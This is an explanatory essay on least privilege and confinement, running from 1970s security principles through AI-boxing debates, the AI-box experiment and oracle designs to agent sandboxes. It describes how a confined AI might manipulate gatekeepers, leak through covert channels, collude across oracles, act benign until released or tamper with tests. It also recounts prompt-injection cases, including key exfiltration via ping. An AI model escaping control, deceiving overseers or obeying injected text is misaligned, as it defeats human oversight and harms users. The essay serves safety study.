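# Least privilege in AI safety, from the AI box to agent sandboxes and AI control

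## What does it mean to give a program only the access it needs?

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or user should have only the access its task requires. A payroll program needs to read salaries but not email. Engineers named the rule in the early 1970s, when many people shared one large computer and each person's programs had to stay out of everyone else's files. Writers on AI risk later took the idea to an extreme in AI boxing, the proposal to run a powerful AI on an isolated system with very few channels to the outside. Today the rule applies to AI agents, which read email, edit files and run commands for their users. Confinement, another idea from the early 1970s, concerns what a program can pass on about the data it has read.

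### The principles of 1975

Saltzer credited the rule to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (1973), a short memo about a time-sharing system at MIT. He published the rule as one of five design principles in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1974). Saltzer and Schroeder expanded the list to eight in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and textbooks still cite that version.

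Saltzer and Schroeder offered principles because nobody knew how to show that a large system was secure. An engineer would have to show that no unauthorised use was possible, which means anticipating every threat. Testers who tried to break into the general-purpose systems of the day kept succeeding. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore presented their principles as warnings that a design deserves a second look if it breaks one of them.

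An airline's booking system illustrates least privilege. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for any passenger whose name the agent can supply, but cannot print the full passenger list for a flight. If the police ask for the list, the agent has to refer the request to a manager. This limits the damage that a mistake or a dishonest employee can do. Saltzer was more interested in another benefit, which is that least privilege leaves less to inspect. Multics kept its most privileged code in a central layer called ring zero, and any program there that used pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) could reach any data in the layer. To vouch for one component of ring zero, an auditor therefore had to read every other program there that used pointers and make sure that none could alter the component's tables. The program that interpreted users' commands ran outside ring zero,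 so the auditor could ignore it.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless someone has granted it. Smith (2012), reviewing the 1975 list, compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can never enter through and people inside may use only in an emergency. The argument for the principle is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves someone off a list of permitted users, that person complains and the administrator corrects the list. An omission from a list of banned users may go unnoticed for years because nobody complains. Multics broke the principle in one place. It let an owner bar a single named person from a project's files, because the alternative was to list every other member of the project by name. Saltzer acknowledged the violation in a footnote.

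Complete mediation means that the system checks every access, every time. An office badge reader does this, so a badge cancelled at noon no longer opens the door at one. A receptionist who waves familiar faces through might admit someone whose badge was cancelled. Designers of computer systems have a reason to take a similar shortcut, because reusing an earlier answer is faster than checking again. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be suspicious of this shortcut and to update every stored answer when somebody's authority changes. The same weakness now turns up in AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote, describes a customer-support agent that keeps relying on approvals stored at start-up. An attacker who takes over one component of the system can then use account-management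 functions that should have required a fresh check.

Smith thought complete mediation sensible but obsolete. On a modern network, firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products each inspect part of the traffic, and no single device has enough information to decide whether to let something through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, revives the principle in a form that answers this objection. It allows several checkpoints, provided that together they examine every security-relevant action before it happens and the agent cannot bypass them. The condition is demanding, but from it engineers know to look for any route to a file, a network or a command that passes no checkpoint.

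Psychological acceptability means that protection must be easy enough for people to use correctly as a matter of routine. Passwords are a familiar example of protection that fails this test. Experts have spent decades telling people to choose passwords that are hard to guess, keep them private and use a different one in each place, but Smith observes that many people do none of this. The designers of Multics gave up a feature to follow this principle. In an early version, each directory had a common list of permissions, which the system added to the separate list of every file inside. One change to the common list could affect each file differently, and users often made mistakes. The designers replaced it with a cruder scheme, in which each new file starts with a copy of the directory's list, because users could predict the result.

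The other four principles are to keep mechanisms simple, avoid designs that depend on secrecy, require two separate keys for sensitive operations where feasible, and share as little machinery between users as possible.

### Lampson's hired program

Least privilege determines whether a program can get data. What the program may do with the data afterwards is a separate question. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a tax adviser, who has to see a client's income but should not pass it on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) had already examined the case where the adviser is a program.

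In Lampson's setting, a customer hires a service, which is a program that belongs to somebody else. Suppose the service prepares tax returns. The customer supplies a year of income records, and the program returns a completed form and a bill. The customer follows least privilege by letting the program open only the income records. The program may still get the sums wrong, but then the customer has the faulty form as evidence and can ask for the money back. It may also send the records to its owner, and the customer will probably never find out. Lampson called the problem of preventing this leak the confinement problem.

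Lampson collected examples of how data could escape and sorted the routes into three kinds. One kind is the storage channel, a place where the hired program can leave information that an outside program can read. A simple example is a file in the owner's directory. The hired program can also send data when it has permission only to read, because many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The hired program opens a file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero, and the owner's program learns which by trying to open the same file for writing. With two more files to signal "sent" and "received", the two programs can pass a stream of bits of any length.

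Legitimate channels are messages that the service has to send to do business. Lampson's example is the bill, since the service's owner must get a copy. If the price can be any whole number of cents from $50.00 to $60.23, there are 1,024 possible bills, so one bill can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Seven bits are enough to leak the customer's age, and the other three can leak which of eight income brackets the customer is in. Restricting the bill to four possible prices cuts this to two bits. Lampson thought that suitable restrictions could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

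Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended as a means of communication. A program that alternates between heavy calculation and heavy disk use changes how fast everything else on the machine runs, and another program can detect the pattern by timing its own work. The signal is noisy, but with codes from information theory, any nonzero effect can carry a message, though perhaps very slowly. Saltzer and Schroeder add a simpler case, in which the program stops and the customer reveals this by asking its author for help. They credit D. Edwards with the phrase "banging on the walls" for all such tricks.

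A confined program must keep no memory between calls, or it could store the customer's data and hand it over when its owner calls it. The simplest sufficient rule is to also isolate the program totally, so that it calls no other program. Lampson dismissed this as "quite impractical", because even an ordinary request to the operating system counts as a call and can leak data. The workable alternative is a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. If the tax program calls an outside currency converter, for example, the converter must run under the same restrictions, or the income figures could leak through it. The chain ends only at programs the customer trusts, which must include the operating system because it cannot itself be confined.

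Lampson proposed that the customer should determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. The customer calculates the bill from a published price list, much as a company issues a purchase order, and the service can refuse the job. The operating system then makes the program follow a pattern of activity the customer has specified, if necessary by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk reads. This may take a lot of computing resources. Customers who can tolerate some leakage can use fewer resources by limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

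Opinions differ on how much of this is achievable. Lampson argued that an operating system worthy of the customer's trust was possible, but conceded that probably no rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Saltzer and Schroeder judged complete confinement on a shared machine to be very difficult and perhaps impossible. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), which extends the customer and the service to AI agents that learn their own strategies, attributes this pessimistic view to Lampson too. Lampson's own conclusion in 1973 was more optimistic, but the pessimistic view follows fairly naturally from his concession. If nobody can list all the channels, a customer can at most close the known ones and narrow those that have to stay open.

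### Doing and revealing

Least privilege limits what a program can do, while confinement limits what it can reveal, and a program can satisfy one without the other. The tax program that can open only the income records satisfies least privilege but may still leak them through the bill. A perfectly confined program can't leak anything, but it can still erase the customer's disk if it has permission to change every file on it.

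A flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, involved both. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file, telling the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and put them into the name of the computer to ping. To look up that name, the developer's machine would send it, keys included, to the attacker's server. The paper counts this as a breach of least privilege, because the agent may not have needed every command with unrestricted arguments at all times, and also as a failure to control where information flows. The lookup resembles Lampson's bill, an ordinary business message with private data encoded in it.

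Total isolation would solve both problems, since a program with no connection to the outside can neither damage anything there nor send information out. Saltzer and Schroeder start their technical account with such a machine, on which the hardware confines each program to its own stretch of memory. Much of the rest of their paper is about how to relax that isolation in a controlled way. They point out that the users of a fully isolated system might as well each have a private computer. The tax program could not even receive the income records or return the form.

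### Agents, tools and injected instructions

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. An agent is an LLM run in a loop until the task ends. In each round, the model proposes an action, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. A tool call is the model's request for an action, such as opening a file, searching the web or sending an email. The model produces only the request, so an engineer can place a check between the request and the action.

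*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes building agent systems on the 1975 list, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call strict adherence to least privilege critical. One of their examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. But least privilege is harder to apply to agents than it was to Multics programs in 1973, when Saltzer reported no serious conflict between the principle and the purpose of Multics. Each Multics program had a definite job, which determined the access it needed. A language model can perform so many functions that, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), it "represents all possible programs at once", and agents typically have access to all their tools, even those the current task doesn't need.

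A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves to a service who is making a request. Anyone who steals an agent's credential can act under the agent's identity.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code inside it can reach. The *Sandbox* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary gives the Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, as a widely used example.

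Prompt injection is text planted in an agent's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One applicant has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter's request and the applicant's line reach the model as one run of text, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them. When the model is part of an agent, planted text can also trigger harmful actions, an attack NIST calls agent hijacking.

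## What was the plan to keep an AI in a box, and why did many think it would fail?

Lampson's customer wanted to stop a hired program from leaking private records. Writers on AI risk asked whether similar isolation could contain a program far more intelligent than the people running it. Under their plan, called AI boxing, developers would question the isolated program, perhaps only through a text terminal, and study its answers before deciding whether to give it more access. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a version of this in 1986. Critics worried less about the box's technical security than about the people reading the AI's answers, who might help it achieve its goals.

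### Vinge's prisoner

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was an early critic of confinement. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called it "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Vinge argued that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom. Each of those years would last about 32 seconds for the captors.

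This prisoner has an ordinary human mind that runs very fast. Vinge expected a real superintelligence to be qualitatively better as well, and doubted that a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight, however fast it ran, so the thought experiment uses the weaker case. But it assumes that the prisoner knows the captors well enough to predict which advice they will follow. Speed helps less with that, because the prisoner has to wait for their replies to learn about them. If a captor takes one minute to type a reply, the prisoner waits almost two years for it. A prisoner who already had a library about the captors would need fewer replies.

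Drexler had also suggested controlling such an AI by rules. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the AI clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so people competing with one another would favour the more dangerous kind. Competition also discourages people from keeping an AI in a box.

### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tested whether a boxed AI could persuade a person to let it out. He believed that an AI more intelligent than any human could take over a person's mind through a text-only terminal. The people he argued with thought a sealed AI would be safe because its keeper could always say no, and they could not imagine anything that even an AI that intelligent could say to change their minds. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private chat while one of them played the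 gatekeeper, who would decide whether to let it out. He would pay $10 if the gatekeeper kept the AI in the box.

Yudkowsky (2002) later wrote up the full rules. The gatekeeper must talk to the AI for an agreed minimum time, which Yudkowsky advised setting at two hours or more, but may resist by any means, including being illogical or dropping out of character. The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count, nor does even getting the gatekeeper to accept plans for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape.

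Other rules favour the AI player. A single gatekeeper decides whether to release the AI and may not consult friends during the game. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the cure works. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed.

The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more. Yudkowsky wanted to stop onlookers from reading the winning argument and deciding it would never have worked on them.

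Yudkowsky played the first game in March 2002 against Nathan Russell and the second that July against David McFadzean, with $20 at stake. Both let him out. The players had agreed beforehand only on the secrecy and the two-hour minimum, but Yudkowsky says he followed the AI player's rules anyway. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, an email from that July, he wrote that the game against McFadzean lasted about four hours.

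People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him, and he played three more games for these much higher stakes. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. These gatekeepers seemed to him more curious than convinced that nobody could persuade them. All he has revealed about his method is that he used no clever trick and "did it the hard way".

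Others have played the game since. Justin Corwin ran 26 games with no time limit. He approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI, reports that both men won many of their games but not all. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, describes one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, and proposes changes to the rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives a losing gatekeeper's account. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

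Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but a single win is enough to refute a gatekeeper who said that nothing could change their mind. Russell and McFadzean had both said so, and another human changed their minds. The games are much weaker evidence of how often persuasion would work. Yudkowsky won three out of five against volunteers who had sought him out, and even if they had been a random sample of gatekeepers, a 95% confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

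Hal Finney, a member of the same mailing list, wondered how committed the first two gatekeepers had been, and what they imagined would happen if they gave in. He suggested that third parties question each gatekeeper in public before the game. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page. Because the winning arguments are secret, nobody else can check whether they would work on a gatekeeper facing a real AI. They might depend on the gatekeeper knowing that the danger was imaginary.

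A real gatekeeper could also have help. One commenter on the frustrated player's account would tell a real AI that its argument sounded plausible, then sleep on it and ask some other smart people. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a games forum, a contributor offers prisoners as a counterexample. Many presumably argue for their release, but few get out that way, because a prison has rules and checks on its guards, and no single guard decides whom to release. Prisoners are no more intelligent than their guards, which weakens the comparison. Still, Yudkowsky's rules leave out the most obvious protection, the old security principle of requiring two keys. He suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but said he had no time to run them.

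Yudkowsky's rules also leave out the kind of escape Vinge described. Vinge's prisoner gets out by giving advice that the captors follow for their own reasons, and they never decide to release anyone. This would not count as a win in Yudkowsky's game, so a gatekeeper who is immune to argument might still fail to contain a real AI.

### Controlling an oracle

One response to a weak gatekeeper is to restrict what the AI can say. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines this approach through the oracle AI, a proposed AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper groups the ways of controlling an oracle into capability control, which limits what the AI can do; motivational control, which shapes its goals; and checks and balances, in which several systems monitor one another.

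Boxing is a form of capability control, and its most familiar version is physical isolation. The operators lock the machine away, keep it off every network and supervise the few connections that remain. Isolation doesn't restrict what the AI's answers contain, and a very capable AI might also find channels that its designers overlooked, as Lampson's hired program did. A related precaution is to give the AI no manipulators, such as robot arms or other machinery, that it could use to break out. But if the AI gives its readers the design for a useful device, they may build it without understanding everything it does.

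Restricting the AI's output can, in the extreme case, limit it to answering yes or no. A single "yes" has little power to persuade, but it also explains nothing. Over a long series of questions, the answers add up to a long message.

The operators can also reset the AI to its earlier state after each answer. It then cannot learn about its questioner from one session to the next or remember a plan that takes several answers to carry out. But the questioner still remembers the earlier answers and may come to depend on them, and the next question may reveal to the AI what it said before.

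Another way to isolate an AI is to let it act freely inside a simulated world while its developers watch how it behaves. But if the AI works out that the world is simulated, it can behave well until they release it. An AI that knows only the simulation can also offer little help with real-world problems.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised keeping precautions simple and inert. Leaving out a network cable fits this advice because the AI has nothing to reprogram or mislead. An automatic alarm that watches the AI is more complex and reacts to what the AI does, so it may have faults of its own, and an AI that learns what sets it off can influence its response.

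The other two families have different weaknesses. Motivational control would make the AI content to stay in its box, but a designer who could reliably do that could probably also make it harmless, and the box would matter much less. Motivational control therefore depends on solving the problem that boxing was supposed to postpone. Bostrom later gave an example of checks and balances in which slightly different oracles all answer the same question, and people see the answer only if the oracles agree. This fails if all the oracles have the same goal and each can predict the others' answers. The 2012 paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

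### Information going in

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers explored the idea of confining AI to a virtual world, which he called a "leakproof singularity". A singularity, in this sense, is a rapid rise in machine intelligence as each generation of AI designs a better one. The whole process would take place inside a simulation whose laws allow no action to reach the outside. The developers would watch and give the resulting AI access to the real world only if it proved benign.

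He then argued that a perfectly leakproof version was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is useful or interesting only if it affects people, and merely observing it lets information out. Even if nobody talked to it, an AI that had read human texts could model its observers and behave in whatever way would lead them to release it. The developers would therefore also have to stop information from leaking in, including any signs that somebody had designed its world. By that standard, a language model is a poor candidate for the box because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

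Chalmers thought a far superhuman AI that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed. He had more hope for the early stages, when the AI was at or somewhat above human level. He thought watching it in a virtual world for a time would almost certainly be safer than giving it a body in the real one. But the computer running the simulation would limit the AI's speed, and simulating something like an entire physical world would take a great deal of processing.

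In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy brought the discussion back to computer security. He defined an AI confinement problem modelled on Lampson's, in which the AI must not exchange information with the outside through any channel, legitimate or covert, without permission from those in charge. His protocol allows only what he called "safe questions", because open-ended ones give the AI room to manipulate people. Simple programs with no power to release the AI handle all contact with it. These programs can't be flattered, but they may have bugs. Yampolskiy did not expect long-term confinement to succeed and presented the protocol as a way to give researchers more time. He also called Yudkowsky's experiments unscientific and thought they were designed to show that confinement was impossible.

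Chalmers answered his commentators in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He welcomed the connection with Lampson but questioned Yampolskiy's view that nobody should ever release the AI, even if there is reason to think it is benign. Chalmers wrote that somebody would probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

### Two designs for a safer oracle

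Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to make the answers of an arbitrarily intelligent AI oracle safe. They assumed that the box itself is perfect, but that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, perhaps through blackmail, a bribe or a show of benevolence. In their model, release earns the oracle the highest possible reward, so an ordinary oracle will always give that answer.

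Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for influencing readers. Suppose an investor wants a forecast of a company's profit. The oracle produces a number, and with some small probability the system hides that number from everyone. If the number is hidden, an automatic scorer later compares it with the real profit and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle receives zero reward and is shut down before the investor reads the forecast, so it would get no reward for an answer that persuaded the investor to release it.

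Let E be the event that the system hides the answer, F the company's profit and o the forecast. The oracle's reward is −(F − o)² if E happens and 0 if it does not. If μ is the average profit to expect when the answer stays hidden, the expected reward is

−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (μ − o)²].

The oracle controls only its forecast o, so it does best by setting o = μ. Nobody reads the forecast when E happens, so the forecast cannot affect μ. The oracle therefore reports what it expects to happen if nobody reads its forecast.

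Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, each company made a fixed profit. If it became public, investors and customers reacted, and the company made 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned to predict the fixed profit, so its error fell to zero only for hidden forecasts. An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts would have a reason to forecast 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

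The design works only for questions that the automatic scorer can score. An oracle will give useful advice on whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. The scorer must also be impossible to manipulate. When the system hides an answer, the users have to do without it. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first may predict this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

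The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. The shortest useful list is yes and no. A longer one might name the companies on a stock exchange, with the oracle's reward ranging from 0 if its choice performs worst over the following week to 1 if it performs best. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one can answer questions whose answers are hard to score. For instance, users can ask which research project to fund, then fund both the oracle's choice and one picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

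People always read these answers, so a forecast can still make itself come true. If investors rush to buy whichever share the oracle names, its answer partly determines which share rises. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where announcing the answer does not change which answer is best. The oracle must also be designed to maximize only the reward for its next answer, or it could split a dangerous message across several answers that are each harmless on their own.

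The designers still have to estimate how long a message can be before it becomes dangerous. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. That is safe if they can check the first half of the answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. Otherwise the oracles might collude, each supplying half of a message that would free them.

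### The cost of a useful answer

Both designs face a trade-off that Chalmers had described in general terms. An answer useful enough to act on also gives the AI a way to influence people. Each extra bit in the low-bandwidth oracle's answer doubles the number of answers it can choose from, whether it is honest or manipulative. The counterfactual oracle can write at length and has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but only when the question has an outcome that a machine can score.

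Least privilege does not remove the difficulty. A payroll program can do its job without access to email, so that access can be removed safely. But an adviser's job is to affect what somebody decides, so an oracle with no influence over its reader is useless. Chalmers pointed out that many of the benefits of a very intelligent AI may also come from connecting it to the internet and to machines. A developer who refuses those connections makes the AI safer but less useful, and Vinge expected competition to discourage that choice.

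*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offered a mathematical argument against boxing. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people. One could then write a program that runs a harmless calculation and does harm only if the calculation finishes. The checker's result would show whether the calculation finishes. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

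*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the core of this argument to a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, but denies that it makes safety research futile. The theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind. Not every box needs a checker, either, since a computer without a network connection cannot send email whatever program it runs. The older argument about persuasion is more troubling for boxing because it applies even when the engineering is perfect.

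### Boxing as one precaution among several

Few defenders of boxing claimed that a box could hold a superintelligence permanently. Turchin (2021) accepts that boxing is a poor solution on its own but argues that, as an additional measure, it could stop some treacherous AIs. He collected the known ideas for boxing and arranged them in layers, following the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. The first layers are a fail-safe design for the AI and limits on its capabilities.

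Several barriers can be much safer than one if they fail independently. Three barriers that each fail one time in ten would then all fail together only one time in a thousand. Independence is harder to assume when the barriers confine an intelligent AI, because the same skill may defeat all of them, and one operator it persuades may be able to switch several off. The one-in-a-thousand estimate is more believable for an AI of modest ability, or for one that causes harm by accident, than for Vinge's superintelligence.

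*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers a more limited use for the box, as a place to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. A prudent team would test such a system before using it, but the tests might be dangerous, since the system could have reasons to tamper with them, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something risky. A follow-up by Babcock and colleagues (2017) proposes guidelines for sandboxing software that would let researchers study programs of any level of intelligence with some protection against leaks, manipulation and cyberattacks from inside. The box has to hold only until the tests are over, and the results may help researchers decide whether to go further.

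Yampolskiy, who worked on both papers, still doubts that confinement can be permanent. In a podcast interview (The Great Simplification, *Ep 233*), he argues that boxing only gains time and that developers should build narrow tools instead of a general superintelligence.

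## How did AI systems come to be connected products instead of sealed ones?

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy were still designing boxes to contain AI in 2017. OpenAI connected a language model to the live web in 2021, and by 2026 people were letting AI agents operate their computers. Developers expanded access one product at a time, often launching with a restriction that they later loosened.

### A browser with ten commands

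In *WebGPT* (December 2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answered questions using a web browser. They wanted answers people could check, so the model had to collect quotations from web pages and base its answers on them.

At each step, the software gave the model a text summary containing the question and part of the current page. The model could reply with one of ten commands, which let it search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, look for a phrase, save a quotation, scroll up or down, jump to the top, go back, or stop browsing in one of two ways. The software ignored anything else the model wrote, but still counted the attempt towards a maximum of 100 actions in the main tests. No command let the model fill in a form or type a web address. This was close to least privilege, since the commands covered little more than finding, reading and quoting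 sources.

Human judges preferred the best browsing model's answers 56% of the time over those of the people who had demonstrated the browser, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit.

Nakano and colleagues also discussed the danger of live web access, which WebGPT had during and after training. A model that could submit forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and training might reward it for doing so. They judged the risk from WebGPT very low, because it could only search and follow existing links and was far from capable of getting around those limits. But they wrote that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise as models become more capable.

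### Search and plugins

Fourteen months later, on 7 February 2023, Microsoft (2023) brought web access to the mass market with a version of Bing that read search results and discussed them with the user. It could plan a trip to Hawaii and supply booking links, but the user had to make the booking. A sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could summarise the page the user had open. Microsoft started with a limited preview and planned to expand it to millions of people within weeks. In its announcement, Microsoft promised safeguards against misinformation and harmful content but did not mention that a web page might contain instructions aimed at the model.

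On 23 March, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced plugins that let ChatGPT call other companies' services, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack. This meant ChatGPT could take actions as well as recommend them. The user chose which plugins to switch on, and the software added a description of each to the model's input to guide when the model called it.

OpenAI restricted the two plugins it ran itself. Its browser could make only GET requests, the kind used to fetch a page, so it could not submit most forms. Some risk remained, because some badly designed websites let a GET request log a user out or delete a file. The other plugin, a code interpreter, ran programs in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the sandbox less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff". Its testers had already found that plugins released without safeguards could carry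 out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received.

### Agents that use a mouse and keyboard

A plugin offers a fixed list of functions, which an engineer can inspect. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* announced a public test of a model that could use ordinary software instead. Claude received screenshots, worked out how many pixels to move the cursor, and clicked or typed. With a mouse and keyboard, an agent can reach almost everything the logged-in user can.

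Claude was not yet good at using a computer. It completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test on which people generally score 70–75%. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes a demonstration in which Claude abandoned its coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic had trained the skill on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and had kept the model off the internet during training for safety reasons. Anthropic argued that releasing computer use early was probably safer, because developers could find the problems before models became capable of catastrophic harm.

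Customers were now responsible for building the box. In *Computer use*, a guide for developers, Anthropic advised them to run the agent with minimal privileges in a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one).

On 23 January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that typed, clicked and scrolled in its own browser (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). It was designed to carry out transactions, which the plugin browser of 2023 had excluded. OpenAI built it into ChatGPT that July.

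Coding agents followed a similar course. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced a software-engineering agent on 16 May. According to OpenAI's *Codex system card*, each copy ran in its own container, and the system cut off the internet after loading the user's code and before the model started work. On 3 June, OpenAI let users turn internet access on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that access was off by default and involved "complex tradeoffs" (quoted in Willison, *Codex agent internet access*, 2025). OpenAI's documentation warned of prompt injection and of stolen code or secrets. The default followed the old principle of refusing access unless someone grants it, but subscribers now had to weigh the tradeoffs themselves.

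By March 2026 Anthropic's coding agent could operate the user's computer. *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked some applications by default, including investment platforms, and had trained the model to avoid risky operations such as moving money. The company warned that this training was not absolute and that Claude would see any private information on the screen. It advised users to start with applications they trusted and to avoid working with sensitive data.

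### Why did companies not try boxing?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, attributes the change to money and competition. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the idea of a boxed AI "rather quaint". An AI that can read a customer's email and browse the web earns more than one that cannot. MIRI argues that if one company kept its AI tightly constrained, a different AI, built by a more reckless developer, would gain control of the future.

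*The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing* (Goldman, 2023) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, declared a race in search and promised to move fast. The new Bing carried advertisements from the first day. That afternoon, executives discussed the launch with investors during a call about the company's advertising business (Microsoft, *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call*, 2023). Customers wanted connected products too. OpenAI wrote that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out.

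Competition is a weaker explanation for WebGPT, a research project meant to make a model's claims easier to verify. OpenAI later suggested that models that do research openly and cite sources might help people supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check. So safety was at least part of the motive for connecting a model to the web.

Companies have also accepted restrictions that made their products less useful or delayed their work. OpenAI kept its code interpreter offline. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused training of unreleased models in the riskier environments for several weeks. Most of that training has resumed with a new monitoring system, but some environments will stay closed until staff have reviewed them. These cases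 are evidence against the claim that companies always connect their models as fast as they can, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that competition makes restrictions temporary.

A commenter on an AI safety forum blamed the critics of boxing instead. The commenter said that optimists had proposed putting dangerous AI in a box, Yudkowsky had convinced them it would not work, and by the 2020s developers had concluded that trying was pointless. Safety advocates were then dismayed to see models go online, the commenter said, though they had never campaigned against it. The commenter wondered whether such a campaign might have delayed the new Bing and ChatGPT plugins by a year or two, but admitted that nobody can know.

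This is partly true, because the best-known arguments against boxing concerned a superintelligence and gave developers little reason to leave a weaker model unconfined. A box that could not hold the prisoner Vinge imagined might easily have held GPT-3. But safety researchers never all opposed boxes. Babcock and colleagues wanted them for testing, and Turchin wanted them as one layer of protection among several. When WebGPT appeared, some people on the same forum objected strongly to training a model with live internet access.

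Others there defended it on safety grounds. They argued that a model capable of serious harm with web access could probably cause it without that access. Only very strict isolation would help much, they said, and it would make research far more expensive. They preferred a less capable model with more access to a more capable one in a box, because the two might be equally useful and the weaker model would be easier to understand. They also expected developers to learn from small failures how to prevent large ones.

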